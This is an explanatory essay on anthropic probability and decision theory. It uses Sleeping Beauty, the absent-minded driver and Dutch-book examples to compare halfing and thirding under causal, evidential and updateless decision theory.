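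Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that in additive games, where each waking's choice adds its own amount to the total, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises the payout she could have expected beforehand. A halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't. In the coupon case, the thirder's value for buying is 2/3 − x, which is the Sunday value of 1 − 1.5x divided by 1.5, the expected number of wakings. Dividing every option's value by 1.5 doesn't change which option is best. Conitzer doesn't think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe, and warns that in other games an odd choice may have nothing to do with her beliefs.

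### The absent-minded driver

A coupon bought on Monday is worth the same whatever Beauty does on Tuesday. The best-known problem where the choice at one stage does change the value of the choice at another comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first motorway exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second takes him home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

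If he can't randomise, his best plan is to continue at both exits, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an exit, he assigns probability 1/2 to being at each one, so leaving now seems worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. He therefore wants to abandon the plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed.

Randomising improves the plan but doesn't remove the conflict. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². This has a maximum of 4/3 when p is 2/3. Over many trips on this plan, he would reach the second exit two thirds as often as the first. If his beliefs are to match these frequencies, he should be 60% confident, on reaching an exit, that it is the first.

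Suppose he then reconsiders his plan for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Weighting these by 60% and 40%, he finds that the best p is now 1/3, half of what he planned. If he had planned on 1/3, he would have had different beliefs and would want to change again. The only plan he would never want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth 1.19, less than the 1.33 from his original plan.

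Both of Briggs's pairings avoid the conflict. Under CDT, the driver changes only his current choice and assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is a thirder, he believes he is at the first exit with probability 0.6 and at the second with probability 0.4. Leaving then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

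Under EDT, whatever he does now he also does at the other exit. A halfer gives each complete journey the probability it had at the bar, however many exits it includes, because every journey includes at least one. His sum is therefore 4p − 3p² again, and he again chooses 2/3. If a follower of EDT uses the thirder's beliefs instead, he counts journeys with two exits twice, and his sum becomes 2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p). The methods compare as follows:

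| How the driver decides | Chance of continuing | Value judged from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Plans at the bar | 67% | 1.33 |
| CDT, thirder | 67% | 1.33 |
| EDT, halfer | 67% | 1.33 |
| EDT, thirder | 53% | 1.28 |
| Revises his plan for this exit and any later one | 44% | 1.19 |

Several economists argued that the causal reading was right. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry held that the driver can determine his action only at his current exit. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied to them and others in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, asking what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to think that a change now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They took no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, though they thought committing to the best plan was obviously the right norm.

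### Which plans pass which test

These agreements are instances of a general result, which Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* for any problem in which one agent forgets things. They credit it to earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer. A plan passes the test for a pairing if an agent who follows the plan, and uses that pairing to form beliefs and evaluate options, never has a reason to depart from the plan.

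The best plan always passes the test for EDT with halving. Any plan that passes that test also passes the test for CDT with thirding, but some plans pass only the CDT test. The driver's version of halving, used here, gives each complete history its prior probability and rules out only histories in which the agent never reaches this situation. Thirding weights each point in a history by how often the agent can expect to be there.

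The CDT test is weaker because it depends only on the slope of the plan's value. For the driver, that slope is 4 − 6p. A thirder who follows CDT calculates that continuing beats leaving by (4 − 6p) / (1 + p), which is the slope divided by the expected number of exits he reaches. If he changes his probability very slightly at both exits, the effect is almost exactly the sum of the effects of changing it at each exit alone. At the best plan no small change helps, so no change at a single exit helps either. But the slope can also be zero, or point away from the best plan, at plans far from the best.

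Wei Dai, who developed an early version of updateless decision theory, gave an example in which the driver's payoffs are 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the end of the road. The driver should never leave. But if his plan is always to leave, then when he reaches an exit he knows it is the first, because he would never have passed one. If he continues now and leaves at the next exit as planned, he gets 0 instead of 1. Under CDT he therefore leaves and gets 1, although he would get 2 by never leaving.

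The value of continuing with probability p is now 1 − p + 2p². It falls from 1 to 0.875 as p rises from 0 to 1/4, and returns to 1 only when p reaches 1/2, so he will never abandon the bad plan by making small improvements. A follower of EDT abandons it immediately, because he compares leaving at both exits with continuing at both.

EDT can also leave an agent with a worse plan when improving it means changing her choices in different situations together. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, an agent goes left or right, forgets which, and then chooses again at a point she can tell apart from the first. She gets 1 for going left twice, 2 for going right twice, and 0 otherwise. If she expects to go left at one point, she should go left at the other under either theory. This is still true if the 2 is replaced with a million, so a plan that passes both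 tests can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. To reach the best plan, she has to choose the two actions together, as she would if she were planning in advance.

An agent might still settle for one of the tests because the best plan can be too hard to find. Deciding whether any plan reaches a given value is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Finding a plan that passes the CDT test appears to be easier. In many of these games, it is exactly as hard as a standard class of problems that involve finding a point on a smooth surface where no small step brings an improvement. Finding a plan that passes the EDT test seems to be harder than that but easier than finding the best plan. If each situation offers only a few options, computers can efficiently find plans that roughly pass either test, though the trapped driver example shows that a plan that passes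 the CDT test may still be poor.

### When the other agent is only similar

The theorems cover exact copies, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend one of the pairings to agents who only partly depend on each other. They begin with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. You can model the predictor as tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the closed box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation leaves the thousand dollars.

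If you might be that simulation, you are in one of three positions, much like Beauty's three wakings. A thirder assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation. Leaving the thousand causes the predictor to put a million in the box if you are the simulation, and costs you $1,000 if you aren't. The expected causal gain from leaving it is therefore 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 = $332,667. Judged beforehand, the expected gain is 750,000 − 251,000 = $499,000, which is 1.5 times that figure, 1.5 being the expected number of positions. A follower of CDT can thus do what EDT recommends without treating her choice as evidence, provided she accepts that she may be inside the predictor.

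This is harder to believe when nobody runs a simulation. In another example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora wakes twice and chooses each time, but a drug makes her forget the first waking. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Theodora thinks much as Dorothea does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3.

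We would get that formula if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder would assign probability 1/7 to being the real one. With these beliefs, a follower of CDT can accept the best plan, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time. But she can also accept never cooperating, or cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst plan. The slope is zero at 36% because the value is lowest there.

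Cooper and colleagues find suitable beliefs for a wide range of such links, including many that no finite number of simulations could reproduce. They need the link to be continuous, meaning that a small change in one agent's probabilities makes only a small change in the other's. For some discontinuous links, no reasonable rule about where you might be always lets a follower of CDT accept the best plan.

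## Testing a rule against the plan you would have made in advance

A Beauty who pays 75p for a coupon loses money on average, but she could get lucky over a few experiments and never notice. A Dutch book, by contrast, is a set of bets, each acceptable to her when offered, that together lose her money however the coin lands.

Both are failures of the same test. The test starts with the policy that has the best expected result, as judged before the experiment begins, and that covers every situation in which the agent might have to choose. Tewolde and colleagues call this policy ex ante optimal. The agent then chooses as each situation arises, using the rule under test and her beliefs at the time. The rule passes if her choices fit the policy. If the rule leads her to accept a Dutch book, it fails badly, because she would have done better to refuse every bet.

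### Beauty and the bookmaker

Briggs built a Dutch book against a thirder who follows EDT. A bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. A tiny sum, ε, makes the bets slightly attractive.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | wins 15 + 2ε | loses 15 − ε |
| Waking bet, Monday | loses 20 − ε | wins 5 + ε |
| Waking bet, Tuesday | she is asleep | wins 5 + ε |
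| Total if she takes them all | loses 5 − 3ε | loses 5 − 3ε |

On Sunday heads and tails are equally likely, so the Sunday bet is worth 1.5ε and she accepts it whatever her views on waking. Once awake, a thirder gives tails 2/3. If she follows EDT, she also expects her other waking to decide as she does, so she counts the winnings on tails twice:

1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × 2(5 + ε) = 5ε/3

This is just above zero, so she accepts, and she ends up 5 − 3ε poorer either way.

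A halfer who follows EDT also counts the winnings twice, but she gives tails a probability of only 1/2. Her sum is 1/2 × (−20 + ε) + 1/2 × 2(5 + ε) = −5 + 1.5ε, so she refuses the bet. A thirder who follows CDT gives tails 2/3 but counts only the bet in front of her. Her sum is 1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × (5 + ε), or about −3.33, so she also refuses. Both take only the Sunday bet, which is the best plan.

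A halfer who follows CDT refuses Briggs's waking bet too, but an earlier book by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock catches her. On Sunday she loses 15 − 2ε on heads or wins 15 + ε on tails. At each waking she wins 10 + ε on heads or loses 10 − ε on tails. She makes the losing bet twice if the coin lands tails, so she again loses 5 − 3ε either way. Leaving out ε where it makes no difference, the four kinds of Beauty value the waking bets like this:

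| | Briggs's waking bet | Hitchcock's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder, EDT | +5ε/3 (accepts) | −10 |
| Halfer, EDT | −5 | −5 |
| Thirder, CDT | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Halfer, CDT | −7.5 | +ε (accepts) |

A guaranteed loss doesn't always count against the bettor. Suppose a bookmaker sells a thirder a bet on Sunday that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, then a bet on Monday that loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails. She seems certain to lose 5. But if he makes the second offer only on Mondays and she knows his plan, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her probability of heads returns to 1/2, and she refuses. If he makes the offer at every waking, she wins the second bet twice on tails and comes out 5 ahead. He can guarantee her loss only by misleading her about the bets, and Briggs doesn't count that as a Dutch book. Hitchcock avoids the problem by having the bookmaker sleep,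 wake and forget on the same schedule as Beauty, so that he can't treat Monday and Tuesday differently.

One fair book, from Kai Draper and Joel Pust, works under either decision theory against halfers who raise their probability of heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. It doesn't work against halfers who stay at 1/2. For example, suppose a halfer of the first kind bets 15 on tails at even odds on Sunday. On Monday the bookmaker tells her the day and offers a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. At 2/3 that bet is fair, so she will accept it if the bookmaker adds any small sweetener, and she then loses about 5 whichever way the coin lands. Following EDT doesn't help her, because she has no other waking bet to count.

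Most of these Dutch books guarantee a loss only for someone who combines a certain belief with a certain decision theory, so the loser can give up either one. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing against Hitchcock's Dutch book by rejecting CDT for Beauty's problem. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that thirding satisfies the standard principles of rational belief, which would explain why thirders aren't vulnerable to Dutch books. Briggs's Dutch book shows that thirders who follow EDT don't have this protection.

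### White rooms and black rooms

Briggs also proved that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are not vulnerable to Dutch books. The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops this assumption and shows that halfers who follow EDT then lose money too.

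One version has two Beauties, who are psychological twins. They share a bank account and want only to increase its balance. Coin tosses determine whether White wakes alone in a white room, Black wakes alone in a black room, or both wake in their separate rooms. Each knows the colour of her own room but not whether the other is awake. On Sunday each can pay 10 for a ticket that returns 21 if only one of them wakes. Anyone who wakes can then pay 24 for a ticket that returns 33 if both are awake. Their net gains are:

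| | Only White wakes (1/4) | Both wake (1/2) | Only Black wakes (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bets, both together | +22 | −20 | +22 |
| White's waking bet | −24 | +9 | no offer |
| Black's waking bet | no offer | +9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bets are worth 1/2 × 22 − 1/2 × 20 = +1, so the Beauties accept them. When White wakes, she can rule out the last column. The probability that both are awake rises to 2/3, and halfers and thirders can agree on this because White never wakes more than once. If she follows EDT, she assumes that Black accepts whenever she does, so accepting is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4. Black reasons the same way, so they both accept when awake and lose 2 overall whatever happens.

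On Sunday, the expected value of accepting the waking bets is 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. White gets a different answer because she counts Black's bet in the middle column, where it wins, and has ruled out the only case where it loses. Under CDT she ignores Black's bet, so accepting is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and she refuses.

Halving protected Beauty from Briggs's Dutch book because it kept the number of wakings out of her beliefs, so that number affected her decision only once, through EDT. White has only one waking in her white room, so there are no extra wakings for halving to leave out, but under EDT she still adds Black's bet to her own.

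A follower of EDT could escape by denying that what White does in a white room is evidence about what Black does in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a reason why the side matters. The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. If accepting raises by g White's estimate of the chance that Black would accept, the bet is worth 2/3 × (9 + 9g) − 8, or 6g − 2, so she accepts whenever g is above 1/3.

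Another way to avoid the loss is to change the reference class. If White uses SSA and treats herself as a random draw from the Beauties who are awake, she gives "both awake" a probability of 1/2 and refuses the bet. This does not work in Conitzer's original version, where a single Beauty always wakes twice. If she would otherwise have woken only once, she has a second waking in a grey room, where no bet is offered. Every world then contains two wakings, so SSA gives 2/3 again. A halfer could still avoid the loss by leaving the grey wakings out of the reference class, but the only apparent reason to exclude them is that they come with no bet.

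A loss shared by two people may not show that either is irrational, since both players in a prisoner's dilemma can also end up worse off than necessary. Conitzer points out that White and Black, unlike those players, want the same thing. When there is only one Beauty, the loss can't be attributed to anyone else.

### Red jackets

White and Black choose alike on different evidence, whereas an appendix to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes people who have the same evidence but might choose differently. DiGiovanni adapts the set-up from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Ten people close their eyes and enter a room. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Each person in a red jacket can see her own jacket but nobody else's. God offers her a bet that wins $(1 + C) on heads and loses $1 on tails.

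Before the toss, each of the ten has a 1/20 chance of winning the bet and a 1/2 chance of losing it. Accepting is therefore worth (1 + C)/20 − 1/2, which is negative whenever C is below 9.

A woman who finds herself in a red jacket and uses the minimal class stays at 50% for heads, because somebody would have her evidence either way. Suppose she cares about everyone's winnings and is certain that everyone else in a red jacket will choose as she does. She then weighs one win on heads against ten losses on tails, for an expected total of 1/2 × (1 + C) − 1/2 × 10. She accepts only if C is above 9, which agrees with the plan she would have made in advance.

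But unconscious factors may weaken the link between their choices, as they could for the twins. If her accepting raises each other person's chance of accepting by only g, she counts 1 + 9g losses on tails and accepts whenever C is above 9g. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts whenever C is above zero. If she updates on having a jacket, she puts the probability of heads at 1/11, because on heads she had only a one-in-ten chance of getting one, and under EDT she accepts when C is above 9 + 90g.

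| How far her choice raises the chance of each other's (g) | EDT without updating: accepts if C is above | EDT with updating: accepts if C is above | Best plan: accept if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Not updating agrees with the advance plan when the link is perfect, and updating agrees with it when there is no link. When the link is partial, not updating makes her too willing to bet and updating makes her too reluctant. For example, with C at 5 and g at 1/2, she values the bet at +$0.25 if she doesn't update. But if everyone with a jacket reasons the same way and accepts, the group wins $6 on heads and loses $10 on tails, an average loss of $2.

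DiGiovanni concludes that even someone who judges beliefs by the plan they lead to has no general reason to prefer not updating. That seems right about the minimal class, but it doesn't apply to updateless choice. Someone who chooses by the earlier plan takes into account the nine-in-ten chance that, on heads, the jacket would have gone to somebody else, which the woman who only declines to update leaves out.

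### Copies who prove different things

In 2026 Finnveden described a similar trap for people who update on mathematical proofs. Let Y1 and Y2 be two unrelated mathematical statements, each with a 50% chance of being true, and let X be the claim that both are true. Many copies of you exist across the universe, and half try to prove Y1 while the other half try to prove Y2. For simplicity, each copy has time to attempt only one statement and succeeds if it is true.

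You prove Y1, so X now has a probability of 50%. If X is true, every copy has a proof and can bet on X, but if X is false, only half of them can. A follower of EDT who thinks that everyone with a proof will decide as she does concludes that twice as much is at stake if X is true, so she will risk up to $2 to win $1. A plan made beforehand would limit the risk to $1, because each copy has a 1/4 chance that it proves its statement and X is true, and a 1/4 chance that it proves its statement and X is false.

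Finnveden's bookmaker exploits the error with two offers to each copy, one before the attempt and one after it succeeds:

| | X is true | Your statement is true, X is false | Your statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | −$1.00 | +$1.10 | 0 |
| After a proof | +$0.70 | −$1.20 | no offer |
| Total | −$0.30 | −$0.10 | 0 |

The early bet is worth 1/4 × 1.10 − 1/4 × 1.00 = $0.025, so you take it. After the proof you give each of the first two columns 50% and count the first one double, so the later bet seems worth 1/2 × 2 × 0.70 − 1/2 × 1.20 = +$0.10. Counting only your own bet would give −$0.25. No copy ever gains overall, but this isn't strictly a Dutch book, because a copy whose statement is false breaks even.

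Finnveden was already persuaded that followers of EDT shouldn't update on observations, but had thought they might still safely change their minds through reasoning. This example suggests that updating on mathematical reasoning can cause the same problem. Finnveden thinks the case against mathematical updating is somewhat weaker, though, because situations like this one are rarer than unreliable evidence about a mathematical fact, and the lottery player who copies itself after winning seems to have no mathematical counterpart.

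A commenter recognised the example as Conitzer's two Beauties, with "proves Y1" in place of "wakes in a white room", and argued that the result has nothing to do with mathematics. The calculation is the same if Y1 is a claim about how fast the universe is expanding, Y2 is a claim about how much ordinary matter it contains, and each copy carries out a conclusive measurement instead of a proof. On this reply, the result depends on which agents you think your choice is correlated with. If you think it is correlated only with the choices of copies who also proved Y1, you refuse the later bet, because the number of those copies doesn't depend on X.

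The reply seems correct, but it doesn't make the trap easy to avoid. Someone who has proved Y1 has little reason to expect a copy who proved Y2 to treat the bet differently, because it looks the same to both of them.

### Choosing by the earlier plan

Finnveden takes Conitzer's Dutch book to show that EDT shouldn't be combined with any updating on observations. An updateless White still gives weight to the world in which only Black wakes, so she values the policy of accepting at −3 and refuses. She avoids the loss in each of these cases, which is to be expected because the test compares her choices with the plan she follows.

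A thirder who follows CDT also passes, refusing Briggs's waking bet, White's bet and Finnveden's later bet, and accepting a bet in a red jacket only when C is above 9. Conitzer's proof about thirders explains why. When payoffs add up, the total splits into separate contributions from each state of information, and such an agent gets each contribution right by itself. Conitzer therefore blames EDT and considers the two-room book a serious problem for it. He allows that the argument may not apply when an act is evidence about a lesion or a prediction rather than about similar decisions.

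Anyone who wants to keep EDT needs another argument for choosing updatelessly. Christiano offers one using two copies, A and B, who each have a button. If A presses hers, she loses $1 and B gains $2. B's button does nothing. Before they know which is which, each expects to gain 50 cents from a policy of pressing. Once A sees her letter, she no longer wants to press if she is selfish. Christiano argues that any two agents could gain by agreeing to value each other's welfare, and that copies are unusually well placed to do so because they start out identical and a fair agreement is obvious. On this view, whether you are updateless depends partly on whom you care about. The forum essay *coherent care* also argues for updateless choice over forms of CDT and EDT that update, without claiming that updateless decision theory is perfect.

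DiGiovanni answers that a follower of EDT who updates can avoid the loss. On Sunday, Beauty has nothing to update on yet, and she can see that taking both bets loses money. If she can bind herself then, she commits to the Sunday bet alone, which is worth 1.5ε. EDT recommends the best available act, and her commitment makes the waking bet unavailable, so she isn't being inconsistent when she later passes up a bet that looks good.

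If she can't bind herself in advance, she wakes with reason to think tails is more likely, and her choice is evidence about what she does in her other waking. DiGiovanni sees no principled objection to acting on both. The world where the coin landed the other way mattered on Sunday, but by the time she wakes it "simply doesn't exist". Someone who replies that her choices should still fit the earlier plan is assuming what the Dutch book was supposed to prove. DiGiovanni treats counterfactual mugging the same way, holding that someone who has the chance to agree in advance to pay should do so, but that someone already in the situation without such an agreement shouldn't pay.

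This is a good answer for an agent who knows what is coming, but many agents don't. One commenter also noted that people often prefer not to commit to a particular act, because their later selves will know more or have more time to think. They would do better to become updateless choosers who no longer favour their own interests. If most agents do this, hardly anyone in the universe will update in the way DiGiovanni defends, which would be strange if that way of updating were correct. DiGiovanni agreed that agents should make this change, taking as their prior whatever they believe when they make it. The others would decline to update because their earlier selves had committed them to doing so. DiGiovanni is under no such commitment, so their example is no reason for DiGiovanni to stop updating.

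The commenter then asked why the prior should date from that moment. You might resolve today to adopt today's prior if you ever conclude that updateless choice is right. If you do reach that conclusion, you could then reason that at 15 you would have made the same resolution had you known about the idea, and go back to the prior you had at 15. DiGiovanni replied that, from your current perspective, there is no mistake to correct. Defenders of updateless choice can't say this so easily, because they hold that the best plan is the one that was best beforehand, and they have to say how long beforehand.

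A plan made in advance has the clearest authority when somebody actually plans in advance. Tewolde and colleagues mention software that runs on many people's phones and has to act for a day without contacting its makers. The makers can choose only one policy for all the phones, and they care about the overall result. A copy that departed from the best policy because of what it had observed would do a worse job by their standards. Beauty, when she wakes on Monday, may not be acting for anyone who chose a policy in advance.

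### Fitting beliefs to bets

DiGiovanni calls it bizarre for followers of EDT to become halfers just because they would lose money as thirders and not as halfers. Nobody is certain which decision theory is right, so Beauty's probability for a coin toss would have to move towards 1/2 when she read a good defence of EDT, and back towards 1/3 when she read a good reply. It would also have to depend on how much she cared about her other waking's money, because a follower of EDT who doesn't care about that money has nothing to count twice. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject in which our beliefs about the world should depend on our views about how to act.

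The objection is strong against anyone who picks beliefs in order to win bets, but weaker against updateless choice, in which Beauty chooses a policy using her prior probabilities. That policy doesn't restrict what she believes when she wakes.

Another commenter compared SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but someone who follows both adds red twice. DiGiovanni rejected the comparison because SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do, so they do different jobs and each needs its own justification. The commenter answered that correct betting odds are the ones that systematically win. The discussion got no further because the two disagree about whether to judge winning from Sunday or from Monday.

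DiGiovanni's March 2026 post *How to not do decision theory backwards* turns this into a general complaint about method. In its example, a friend goes to a casino to play a new game whose rules are too complicated for the friend to work out the odds. The friend explains that playing felt right, so it makes sense to put a higher probability on winning. This reasoning starts from the verdict and works back to the belief. DiGiovanni argues that a verdict such as "refuse this bet" is only a claim that you have good reasons to refuse. A strong feeling that the verdict is right can help you find those reasons, but it can't replace them.

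The post applies the same thought to patterns of choice. Our preferences should come from our values and beliefs, and an awkward pattern across several situations doesn't show what is wrong with any one preference. DiGiovanni says this arguably undermines most Dutch book arguments, and recommends guarding against losses by making commitments instead of changing one's beliefs or values. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, already argued against drawing conclusions about rational belief from how rational agents would behave over time. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends the narrower claim that a halfer's exposure to Dutch books doesn't show that she is irrational.

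DiGiovanni considers the objection that a strong feeling about a verdict might track good reasons we can't yet put into words. DiGiovanni replies that such feelings are reliable only where we have had plenty of feedback, and that nobody has a track record of guessing which undiscovered reasons will turn up. One reader added in support that people's intuitions about these cases differ, so treating them as evidence in their own right seems to imply that there is no single correct decision theory, and that a method shouldn't settle that question in advance.

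A defender of the plan can still hold on to it, because a guaranteed loss is more than a feeling that a verdict is odd. Beauty wants money, so she can cite the certain loss as her reason for following Sunday's plan. The post lists "It seems irrational to be dynamically inconsistent" among the things that could count as a reason. DiGiovanni and the defenders of updateless choice can therefore accept the same method and still disagree about how much that reason should matter to someone who has already woken up.
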